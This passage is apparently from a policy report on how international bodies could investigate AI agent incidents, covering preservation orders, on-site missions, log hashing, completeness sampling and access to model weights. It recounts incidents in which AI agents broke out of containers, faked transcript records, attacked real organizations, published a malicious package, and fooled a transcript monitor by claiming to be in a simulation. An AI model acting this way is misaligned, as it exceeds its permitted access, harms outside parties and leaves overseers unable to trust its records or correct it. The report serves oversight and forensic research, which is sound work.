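UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) was another victim that had to rely on outsiders for an explanation. It disclosed in late September that OpenAI had notified it about a "rogue AI model". According to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), UNCTAD said the model had targeted its statistics site more than 16,000 times between April and June, without compromising confidential information or disrupting the service. The agency called for mandatory reporting.

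Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, reported that Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent engineer working on the same case, counted more than 16,000 scans between April 13 and June 19 and thought it highly likely that OpenAI had run the agents. Some of the pages the agents built carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1". Howard-Jones also found 54 internet addresses connected with UNCTAD-related activity on a small public wiki, and 45 of them had edited the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. The agents were trying to get public statistics and continued even though the site limited 82 of their requests.

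Over ten weeks, 16,000 requests come to about 240 a day, which a public website can normally absorb. No government would send inspectors over this, but a letter asking for clarification would be proportionate. It could settle basic points, such as whether UNCTAD first heard about the activity from the engineer Howard-Jones or from OpenAI. Howard-Jones told the agency's security team about part of the activity before publishing. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

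The matching totals are strong confirmation only if the parties reached them independently, and they may not have. UNCTAD could have counted the requests in its own logs or repeated a figure that someone gave it. An international body should therefore ask each party how it arrived at its number. If UNCTAD's logs, OpenAI's transcripts and Howard-Jones's outside records separately produced similar totals for the same dates, there would be little left to dispute about what happened.

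A body handling both cases might also notice that the last UNCTAD scan came within about a day of the Medicare breach. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth asking OpenAI whether the same set of agents was involved and why the scanning stopped. Neither Services Australia nor UNCTAD had much reason to ask these questions on its own.

A request for clarification about the Medicare portal or the UNCTAD site can establish dates, affected systems and a reasonable idea of who else to warn, because both the developer and the site's operator have evidence of those facts. The developer holds most of the evidence about the cause. If a body had written to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack, it would presumably have received the company's explanation of the agents' motives, which METR disputed after reading the transcripts. It would presumably not have learned that OpenAI's first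 search for those transcripts was incomplete.

### Records have to outlast the correspondence

Because those questions remain unanswered, the request itself should trigger a duty to preserve records. Companies routinely delete logs to save money and protect customers' privacy. If the duty began only when someone found the reply inadequate, deletion could continue during the 10 days allowed for answering and every later round of letters.

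The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention already offers a model from criminal law. One country can ask another to have stored computer data frozen while it prepares a formal request to obtain it. The freeze lasts at least 60 days. The company keeps the data and does not have to show it to anyone at that stage. Australia and the United States are parties to the convention, but China is not. The convention also serves criminal investigations, and it is uncertain whether a crime took place when nobody told an AI agent to break in.

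For an AI incident, the order should cover the agents' transcripts, the logs of the systems they ran on, monitoring alerts, the exact model version, and staff messages about what to disclose. Encrypting a dangerous model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, would satisfy the duty as long as someone keeps the key. The developer could deposit hashes of the files with the body on the first day.

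Victims need the same instruction. Services Australia began repairing and hardening its systems on September 14, while it was still checking OpenAI's account. That was the right priority, but repairs can overwrite traces of an intrusion, so staff should copy the server and its logs first.

A broad order would be expensive and could leave companies holding millions of customers' conversations for no good reason. The body should limit each order to named systems and dates, and the order should lapse unless the body renews it. A dishonest company might treat the letter as a warning to start deleting files, which it can do today without breaking any such rule. Once it has received a dated order, missing files would themselves be a breach, and the body could report that without first proving what the files contained.

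Even so, an order sent with the first letter can come too late. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for only 60 days, those from June 19 would have been deleted in August, before anyone in Australia knew to look for them. A developer should therefore have to preserve its records, and warn the victim to do the same, as soon as it finds an incident itself. In the Medicare case, that would have been by August 12.

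## What could a fact-finding mission do that letters could not?

When a company answers a letter, its own staff decide which records to search, whom to ask and what to leave out. Even if the company has been ordered to preserve its records, outsiders see only the answer. A fact-finding mission must first be given access, but it then puts investigators in the building during the search. They can ask for a different search, question the engineer who saw the first alert, and make their own copies of the records.

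### Who can send a mission, and who can refuse it

Most international missions travel by invitation. The host government agrees to the dates, the places and often the questions, as China did before the COVID-19 study in Wuhan. Agreement can take only days if the host wants the visit, but the host can also limit the visit or end it.

A treaty can give inspectors a standing right of entry. States consent once, when they join, and a state that later turns a team away breaks the treaty. Enforcing this right against private owners also requires domestic law. Australia passed such a law for chemical weapons three years before the treaty banning them took effect. The law covers the conduct of inspections and makes it an offense to interfere with monitoring equipment or make false statements (Australian Government, 1994). Without a similar law in the United States, an AI company in San Francisco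 could refuse entry to a mission that had a treaty right to inspect it.

The UN Secretary-General can also send a mission. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to look into any member state's report of a chemical or biological attack, using experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. The Security Council does not have to vote, so no permanent member can veto the mission. But the mission cannot enter the state where the evidence is unless that state agrees. The mechanism matters most for biological weapons, because the treaty that bans them has no inspectors.

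AI has no inspectors either, so this is probably the quickest kind of mission to set up. A General Assembly resolution could ask the Secretary-General to keep a list of AI and computer forensics experts and send them when a member state reports a serious incident. Barbados could then invite a team to a bank in Bridgetown, and no other government could stop it. The team would still need American consent to question a developer in California.

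### The inspection that no state has requested

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, and the other state must permit it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, picks the inspection team.

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The director-general must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, the Council can cancel the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Cancelling requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so a few allies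 of the accused state cannot block it.

The treaty's technical annex sets the rules for inspections. The accuser draws a perimeter around the site on a diagram. If the accused state objects, it can propose a wider perimeter that encloses the first, and if talks fail, the wider one applies. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must let inspectors inside the original perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect.

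Inside the site, managed access allows the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. Inspectors at a chemical plant lose little from this, because the evidence is in the pipes and drains. An AI mission that accepted the same restrictions would have almost nothing left to inspect.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The accuser must explain its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies learned about the site. The notice period and the 108 hours add up to five days, long enough to clear out a small laboratory. A clean result would embarrass the accuser. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused the right and should help pay for it. The accused can also demand an inspection in return.

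Governments have mostly acted on their suspicions in other ways. After American officials concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical agents, the United States imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation followed. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to Syria's weapons program. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The argument is persuasive for the bombed sites, which inspectors could have searched intact. A request would have helped less in Douma itself, where Syria had already agreed to a visit but the team could not get in safely.

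Challenge inspections, like the IAEA's special inspections, suggest that a power will go unused if invoking it amounts to an accusation. An AI body should be able to start a mission itself, and should do so for every incident above a set level of harm. A visit would then imply no more guilt than the arrival of investigators after a plane crash. The body should also copy two of Article IX's rules unchanged, that stopping a mission takes a large majority and that the final report must assess how much access and cooperation the team received.

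### What happened in Syria

Syria's civil war tested nearly every other form of mission. In March 2013, the Syrian government asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Britain and France wanted the team to examine other alleged attacks, and the argument over where it could go lasted months. The inspectors, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, reached Damascus on August 18. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Damascus suburbs a short drive from their hotel and killed hundreds of people.

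Syria agreed to a visit on August 25. Snipers fired at the lead car the next day, but the inspectors went in anyway. Working during short ceasefires, they measured rockets, collected soil, interviewed survivors, and took samples of their blood. The inspectors never reached Khan al-Assal, but on September 16 they reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin.

Letters could not have produced that finding, though the inspectors were nearby only because the argument had delayed them. They also recorded that other people had walked over the sites before and during their visits and might have moved evidence.

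The mission's mandate covered whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. Its report gave the angles at which some rockets had struck, and outside analysts used those angles to reach conflicting conclusions about the launch site.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty that autumn. In 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission with Syria's consent. This mission also had no mandate to say who was responsible. Armed men attacked its convoy that May. Afterwards the team did much of its work outside Syria, interviewing witnesses and taking samples from patients who had crossed into Turkey.

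The team lost important evidence at Douma because it could not enter the city until two weeks after the attack. The attack took place on April 7, 2018, and the inspectors arrived in Damascus a week later. Syria and Russia, which controlled the area, said it was not yet safe. A UN security team checking the route then came under fire, and the inspectors did not enter Douma until April 21. By then people had buried the dead, so the inspectors could not examine the bodies. Western officials suspected tampering, which Russia denied. In its final report, in March 2019, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon.

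In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a separate body to name perpetrators, a joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW. It held Islamic State responsible for two attacks and Syrian government forces for four, including a 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators had not visited the town because it was too dangerous, and Russia used that to dismiss their work. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal, and the mandate ended in November 2017.

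The next June, the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself, through a new Investigation and Identification Team. Russia could not veto the decision. Syria refused to deal with the team. In 2020 the Executive Council expressed "deep concern" that Syria had not cooperated or provided access, HSToday reported. The team worked from witnesses, files and samples that others had collected. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to conclude that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders on Douma, killing 43 people. OPCW members had suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but tougher measures stalled in the Security Council, according to Wasil.

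Separating the question of whether an attack happened from the question of who was responsible helped in Syria. The government admitted teams that had no authority to assign blame, and the samples they took were still usable years later, when another team could identify who was responsible. But the public waited almost five years for an official answer on who carried out the Douma attack, and meanwhile every side promoted its own. The separation did not protect the fact-finders from criticism, since Russia disputed their findings too.

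An AI body would gain less from this split. To establish that an AI agent moved a bank's money, investigators usually need the developer's transcript, which identifies the developer. It would make more sense for one team to explain what caused the event and for courts or regulators to decide whom to penalize. The mission should still collect everything relevant to responsibility while it has access, whatever its first report covers, because it may never get access again.

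### Sending a mission to the island bank

In the invented case of the island bank, where a contractor's AI agent misdirected transfers, a mission could visit four places. One is the cloud provider, which rents computers to the developer.

| Place | What a visit could settle | Whom to interview | What to copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | What staff changed after the alarm | The night staff, and the administrator who gave the agent its permissions | Payment and login records, and the server as it stood before repairs |
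| Contractor | What the agent's instructions were, and who could have altered them | The employee who set the task | Instructions, settings and login records |
| Developer | How staff searched for transcripts, and what the search may have missed | The engineer on call, the staff who ran the search, and whoever decided when to tell the bank | Transcripts, monitoring alerts and the exact model version |
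| Cloud provider | Whether another company's records agree with the developer's | The engineers responsible for the servers | The memory of machines still running, then network records |

The order in which a mission copies data matters more than the order in which it visits sites. Forensic specialists start with whatever will disappear soonest. A running computer's memory can show which programs were active and what they were connected to, but it is lost when the computer restarts. Temporary files may last a few days and logs a few weeks, while backups can usually be copied later.

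Testimony also becomes less reliable with time, because employees will compare recollections, talk to lawyers and settle on a common version of events, often without meaning to deceive anyone. The five days the chemical treaty allows before entry would be far too long a delay for any of this evidence. Monitoring the site's exits in the meantime would not help, because data can be sent out over a network.

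A forensic specialist and an engineer who knows the developer's type of system should therefore arrive within a day, while the full team assembles. They would watch the company's staff make the copies, then compute a hash of each file on the spot and leave a sealed duplicate with the company. If anyone later accused the mission of inventing evidence, comparing the two copies could settle the dispute.

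The full team might have ten members:

- a leader with experience of accident investigation
- two computer forensics specialists
- two engineers who have trained AI agents
- a cloud systems engineer
- a specialist in bank payments
- two interviewers, one of them trained to study how organizations make mistakes
- a lawyer who knows the local rules on evidence and privacy

The two training engineers would be the hardest to recruit, because most people with that experience work or have worked for a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things outside evaluators need, and rules out anyone who holds equity in the company they evaluate. An international body would want the same rule, plus a waiting period for former employees. The body should let a company object to a particular person for a stated reason, but should make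 the decision itself.

It could also test its laboratories in advance. Laboratories in the OPCW's designated network take part in proficiency tests to keep their status, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. An AI body could give candidate laboratories transcripts with a few planted alterations and see which laboratories found the changes.

Interviews should begin in the first days, with the people closest to the event. An on-call engineer is more likely to admit ignoring an alert if no manager is in the room. Employees should be able to bring their own lawyer, and the company should have to promise not to punish them for what they say. The interviewers also need to see staff messages from the time of the incident, because people misremember and the messages show who else to interview.

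### Evaluators already in the building

A fact-finding mission arrives after the event, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outsiders in place beforehand. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he set out principles for American legislation in an essay published on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, one of which is embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

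Anthropic was already publishing risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei wrote in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A letter to a developer has the same weakness, because the developer chooses what to include in its reply.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, speak to employees directly and report incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator and stands to gain from such programs, but most of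 the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, which supports Apollo's argument.

Anthropic has gone furthest so far. It gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, though it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brings in the AI research organizations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

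Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment starting in early December. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will see at least one internal model but may not publish results about any, so it could tell the public nothing about a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the uncensored report. This is a useful safeguard inside the company but does little for a victim abroad.

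Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under its interview rule, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip, but it would severely hinder a root-cause investigation, because if an engineer argued for stopping a test and lost, that engineer's word may be the only evidence.

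Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the program as voluntary work with good partners but insists that it does not meet Altman's promise.

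Six American companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

Even with much better terms, resident evaluators could not replace a mission. They can see only one company's records, while the island bank's case involves four organizations. They cannot be stationed everywhere that people run a model anyone can download. They may also grow close to the people they watch. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, limits how long each one stays at a site. Evaluators can also have financial ties to the company. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which makes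 Accenture a business partner of the company whose models it will assess.

Residents would be most valuable in the hours before a mission arrives. They would know where the logs are, what normal activity looks like and whom to call, and they could witness the first copies being made. Once the mission arrives, they should hand over to it and be treated as witnesses. If a resident saw the early alerts and said nothing, the investigators would need to find out why.

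### Does an AI incident have a site?

Inspectors in Syria had craters and gas cylinders to examine. An AI agent may run on servers in three countries and leave no physical evidence at any of them, and its logs look the same in Geneva as in San Francisco. If the only evidence is files, sending a mission to read them might seem needlessly expensive.

The objection is right that investigators would learn very little by walking through a data center, except when they need to copy the memory of a particular machine. They could also do much of the analysis elsewhere, once they have records they trust.

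Getting those records is the difficult part. During the six days at OpenAI, METR's researchers relied on company staff to fetch the data and learned only gradually how much the first search had missed. An investigator sitting beside the person running the search can read the search terms, see how many results come back and ask for another search. A remote account with full search rights would allow some of this, but companies are unlikely to offer one to a foreign team, since even the evaluators they invite have to work on site with company equipment.

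Interviews also go better in person. On a video call, the company can choose who appears and who listens off camera. On site, investigators can ask who sits at the next desk, and an employee can approach them in a corridor. Von Arx valued conversations with employees for the same reason: "They tell you what you're missing."

Someone independent also has to watch the copying, because a hash cannot show that a file came from the right machine or that staff copied the whole folder. In the island bank's case, that machine could be an ocean away from the harm.

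## What access to logs and model weights would investigators need?

Investigators at a developer's offices could ask for anything from one night's login records to the model itself. Most of their work requires only records. Access to the model matters when the records show what an agent did but leave several possible explanations for it. Even then, investigators can usually run the model where it is instead of taking a copy.

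### Which record answers which question?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and filters. Contextual factors come from outside the agent, such as hidden instructions on a web page it reads. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handles a task, such as overlooking a file. The term does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

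The 4,000 transfers at the island bank could have been caused by badly designed training, an instruction hidden in a customer's record, or an agent confusing old account numbers with current ones. Investigators need more than the bank's financial records to tell which explanation is correct.

| Question | Evidence | Usual holder | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine connected, when, and under which account? | Network and access logs | Victim, cloud provider, developer | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
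| What did the agent read, do and write in its reasoning? | Transcript | Developer | Reasons the model did not write down |
| What did its actions change? | Logs of the tools it used, such as a payment service | The tool's provider | Why the agent used the tool |
| What had people told it to do? | System instructions (standing orders that come before the user's request) and the request itself | Developer, customer | Instructions it picked up along the way |
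| Which model was it? | Version and settings | Developer | Why this version behaved differently from the last |
| What should have stopped it? | Safeguard settings and monitoring alerts | Developer | Whether other settings would have worked |
| Where did the tendency come from? | Training records | Developer | Whether a suspected part of the training made the difference |
| Would it happen again? | The model itself | Developer | How far a test matches the real event |

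Public information rarely covers the lower half of this table. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from a genuine request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Better detection might solve the first problem but would do little for the second. To find out which happened, investigators would need the transcript, including the model's reasoning, and a record of what Microsoft changed.

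Access logs are much more useful if they record the account used for each action. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of security incidents involving agents, points out that this record can show whether someone managed accounts badly or the agent got around the controls. If the bank's agent made the transfers with the account it was supposed to use, the bank had given that account too much power. If the agent instead used an administrator's password it found in a file, the bank has a different problem to fix, and the developer also has one.

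Investigators should also get logs from both the company running an agent and the providers of the tools it uses. The company's logs are better for understanding the agent's overall behavior, while a tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's effects, according to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). The Hugging Face case provides a stronger reason to get both, since it showed that a transcript can be false. Some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers, the closed environments they ran in, and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. The transcript then recorded one command while the computer ran another. METR found a test in which a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the successful fakes METR found were small and obvious, but a better one might be impossible to detect from the transcript alone. A log on a server outside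 the agent's control could expose it.

Investigators would also need the safeguard settings, which are easy to overlook. Developers often switch off their usual filters for security tests, so an incident in a test may reveal little about the product that customers use. With the settings and the transcripts, investigators can check what other safeguards would have done. When Anthropic did this after its models attacked outside companies during tests, it found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitoring system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Investigators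 who use AI to read transcripts should therefore run it both with and without the reasoning.

### Incidents that only the records revealed

Anthropic found those attacks because it had kept its transcripts. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a supposedly closed test. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

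In the most damaging incident, the model accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. By the time Anthropic published its findings on July 30, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts, quite possibly nobody would have known about the incidents.

The review was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find runs that might have had internet access missed some of them. Staff found this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the missed runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

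About seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery. Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of its tests, but developers keep customers' data for much less time. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under the 30-day default, the January and April transcripts would have been deleted before anyone looked. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If the island bank's contractor had such an agreement, there might be no transcript to request.

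Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period for complete logs, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. This is sensible, but the default matters most, because nobody had marked Anthropic's test runs as dangerous and so the default would have applied to them. A year would be a reasonable minimum for a developer's own tests, which contain few customer secrets. For customer use, developers could compromise by deleting conversations early but keeping a list of the actions agents took on outside systems, with times and accounts. Investigators could then establish that an agent had accessed a bank's systems, even if they could no longer read its reasoning.

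### What does a dated hash prove?

Old records are useful only if investigators can tell whether someone has changed them. A developer could deposit a hash of each day's logs, a short code computed from the file, with an outside body. Investigators could then recompute the hash from the logs they receive and check that it matches. With SHA-256, a common hash formula, the code is 64 characters long however long the file is. The same file always gives the same code. If someone changes even one digit in the file, the code changes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

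Suppose that at midnight on June 1 a developer sends an international body the hash of that day's logs. In September, investigators collect the logs and compute the hash themselves. If the two hashes match, the logs are the same file the developer had at midnight on June 1.

Matching hashes do not prove that the logs are true or complete. If an agent faked an entry in the afternoon, a hash computed at midnight would still match the faked log. If the hashes don't match, investigators know that the file changed, but not who changed it or what the original contained. Developers should therefore hash records within minutes of creating them, on a system that their agents cannot reach, and keep a protected copy of the records.

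A developer can also arrange its hashes so that investigators can verify one transcript without seeing the rest. It hashes each transcript separately, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash covers the whole day. If investigators later need one transcript out of a million, the developer can hand it over with about 20 of the intermediate hashes. Investigators can then recompute the day's hash and confirm that the transcript belonged to the set. The developer should also deposit the number of transcripts, because that makes it harder to leave some out later.

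Hashing alone does not hide short, predictable log entries. If an entry could only be "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which hash matched. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the company keeps the string for investigators.

### How can investigators tell whether records are missing?

Investigators can use a hash to check that a file hasn't been altered, but they need a separate test to check that it is complete. METR tested the completeness of its set of OpenAI transcripts by comparing it with a different record, the message board the agents had used. It drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the action that posted each one.

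The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's container had erased recent activity. It found no author for the last message.

The arithmetic is easiest for a sample in which nothing is missing. Suppose that a share p of all the messages has no matching transcript. A random message then has a match with probability 1 − p, and all n messages in a sample have one with probability (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper limit, investigators look for the value of p at which a perfect sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

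(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If all 100 messages in a sample had transcripts, investigators could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all the messages lacked one. With a sample of 300, that limit would fall to about 1%.

One of the 100 messages in METR's sample had an author missing from its set of agents, so 3/n is too low, and the same method gives an upper limit of about 4.7%. METR concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages. The sample barely supports "over 95%", and "well over" reflects the best estimate of 99%.

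METR estimated that it had a lower share of the activity itself, slightly over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps. Seven of the 100 messages failed this stricter test, so the sample alone cannot rule out that up to about 13% of the activity was missing. METR separately estimated that container resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which makes the figure of slightly over 90% more likely.

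A search can miss a record that exists. METR searched its earlier, much smaller set of transcripts and matched three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and matched six. Investigators should repeat a failed search with a different method before accusing a company of withholding anything.

The test also covers only what is on the list being sampled. METR's sample could not include agents that read the message board without posting, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. Anthropic's first review had the same weakness. Sampling more of the 141,006 runs would not have revealed runs that the search had left off the list.

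The best list is therefore one held by somebody other than the developer. In the island bank's case, investigators could take the bank's own list of 4,000 wrong transfers and try to trace each one to the developer's transcripts. A computer might match all of them in minutes. If a person had to read the surrounding records each time, a random sample of 300 would be enough. If investigators successfully traced all 300, probably at most about 1% of the transfers, or 40, would lack a transcript. That would be enough to explain the night as a whole, but it wouldn't rule out a thief who used the confusion to make one large transfer, so investigators should also check the largest and strangest transfers individually.

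Investigators also need to check the times of events. To estimate the times missing from OpenAI's transcripts, METR looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example by asking the computer for the date, and filled in the times in between. It then hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and predicted each from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Errors that large are rare, but one could reverse the apparent order of an alert and the attack it should have stopped. Investigators should therefore ask the developer for the exact times of the few events on which their conclusions depend, as METR did for 20 actions.

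### What the model can add to its transcript

Even a complete and genuine transcript may not show why an agent acted as it did. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup than of the models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models had written that they were in one. By September, Anthropic had experimented on the models and withdrawn much of this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

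Investigators could have five levels of access to a model.

| Level of access | What investigators can do | Which causal question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Ask the same version about its instructions or its actions | Does it misunderstand a rule? |
| Run it with its reasoning visible | Repeat the task many times, changing one detail at a time | Which instruction or piece of information made the difference, and how often does the behavior recur? |
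| Examine its internal activity | Measure the numbers inside the model as it works | Do its written reasons match what it was processing? |
| Retrain variants | Train versions with and without a suspected ingredient | Did part of the training cause the behavior? |
| Hold the weights | Run it, examine it and adapt it without the developer's help | No new question, but the developer cannot interfere |

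Questioning the model is the easiest method and the least reliable. The worst of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. Researchers later fed the model its own transcript up to various points and asked whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged this in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. An investigator who asked once, in one way, could have concluded either that the model recognized the possible harm or that it did not.

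Anthropic learned more by running fresh copies of Mythos 5 on each result from the incident separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real for only 1% of its actions. So it could recognize the real internet, but something about the long task had biased its reading of the evidence.

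The researchers then edited the transcript and ran the model from there. When they added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. About 45% of runs still went ahead, the same share as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet ended attempts to upload the package by the original route, and even then 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to upload it.

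An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded quite differently. It had attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. In reruns of the unedited transcript, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time, and adding more proof that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless page reads. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had acted on the assumption that it had permission, so clearer instructions about permitted targets would probably have prevented the attack. Such instructions would have been less dependable for Mythos 5, because a reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came at the end of its input, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps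 after it.

These results are the best argument for letting investigators run the model, because they distinguish two causes that looked alike in the transcripts. METR lost the chance to run such tests when OpenAI locked away the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

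Investigators who rerun an incident cannot safely let the model attack the real internet again, so they have to simulate it, and the model may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation. Reruns can also miss rare behavior. If 300 reruns produce no repeat, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about 1% under those test conditions. A developer that gives its agents a million similar tasks each week could still see up to 10,000 repeats in that week.

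Measurements inside the model added less. Anthropic's tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 expressed more confidence in some of its statements than its internal state indicated, but the company warns that one of these tools can produce made-up explanations. Its researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, even though those had misled them in July. For now, an investigating body should use such measurements to find leads and should not base a finding against a company on them.

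To answer questions about training, investigators would need both training records and the ability to retrain the model. Anthropic's records showed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping, and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. To test whether such exercises mattered, Anthropic resumed training from a state saved midway through, using a wider set of them. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, though it found no single root cause.

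Investigators would want both the records, which identify a decision and the reasons for it, and the retraining, which shows that the decision probably made a difference. But partially retraining a leading model can be very expensive, so investigators should reserve it for severe incidents and for cases where several incidents point to the same part of the training.

### Why not take a copy?

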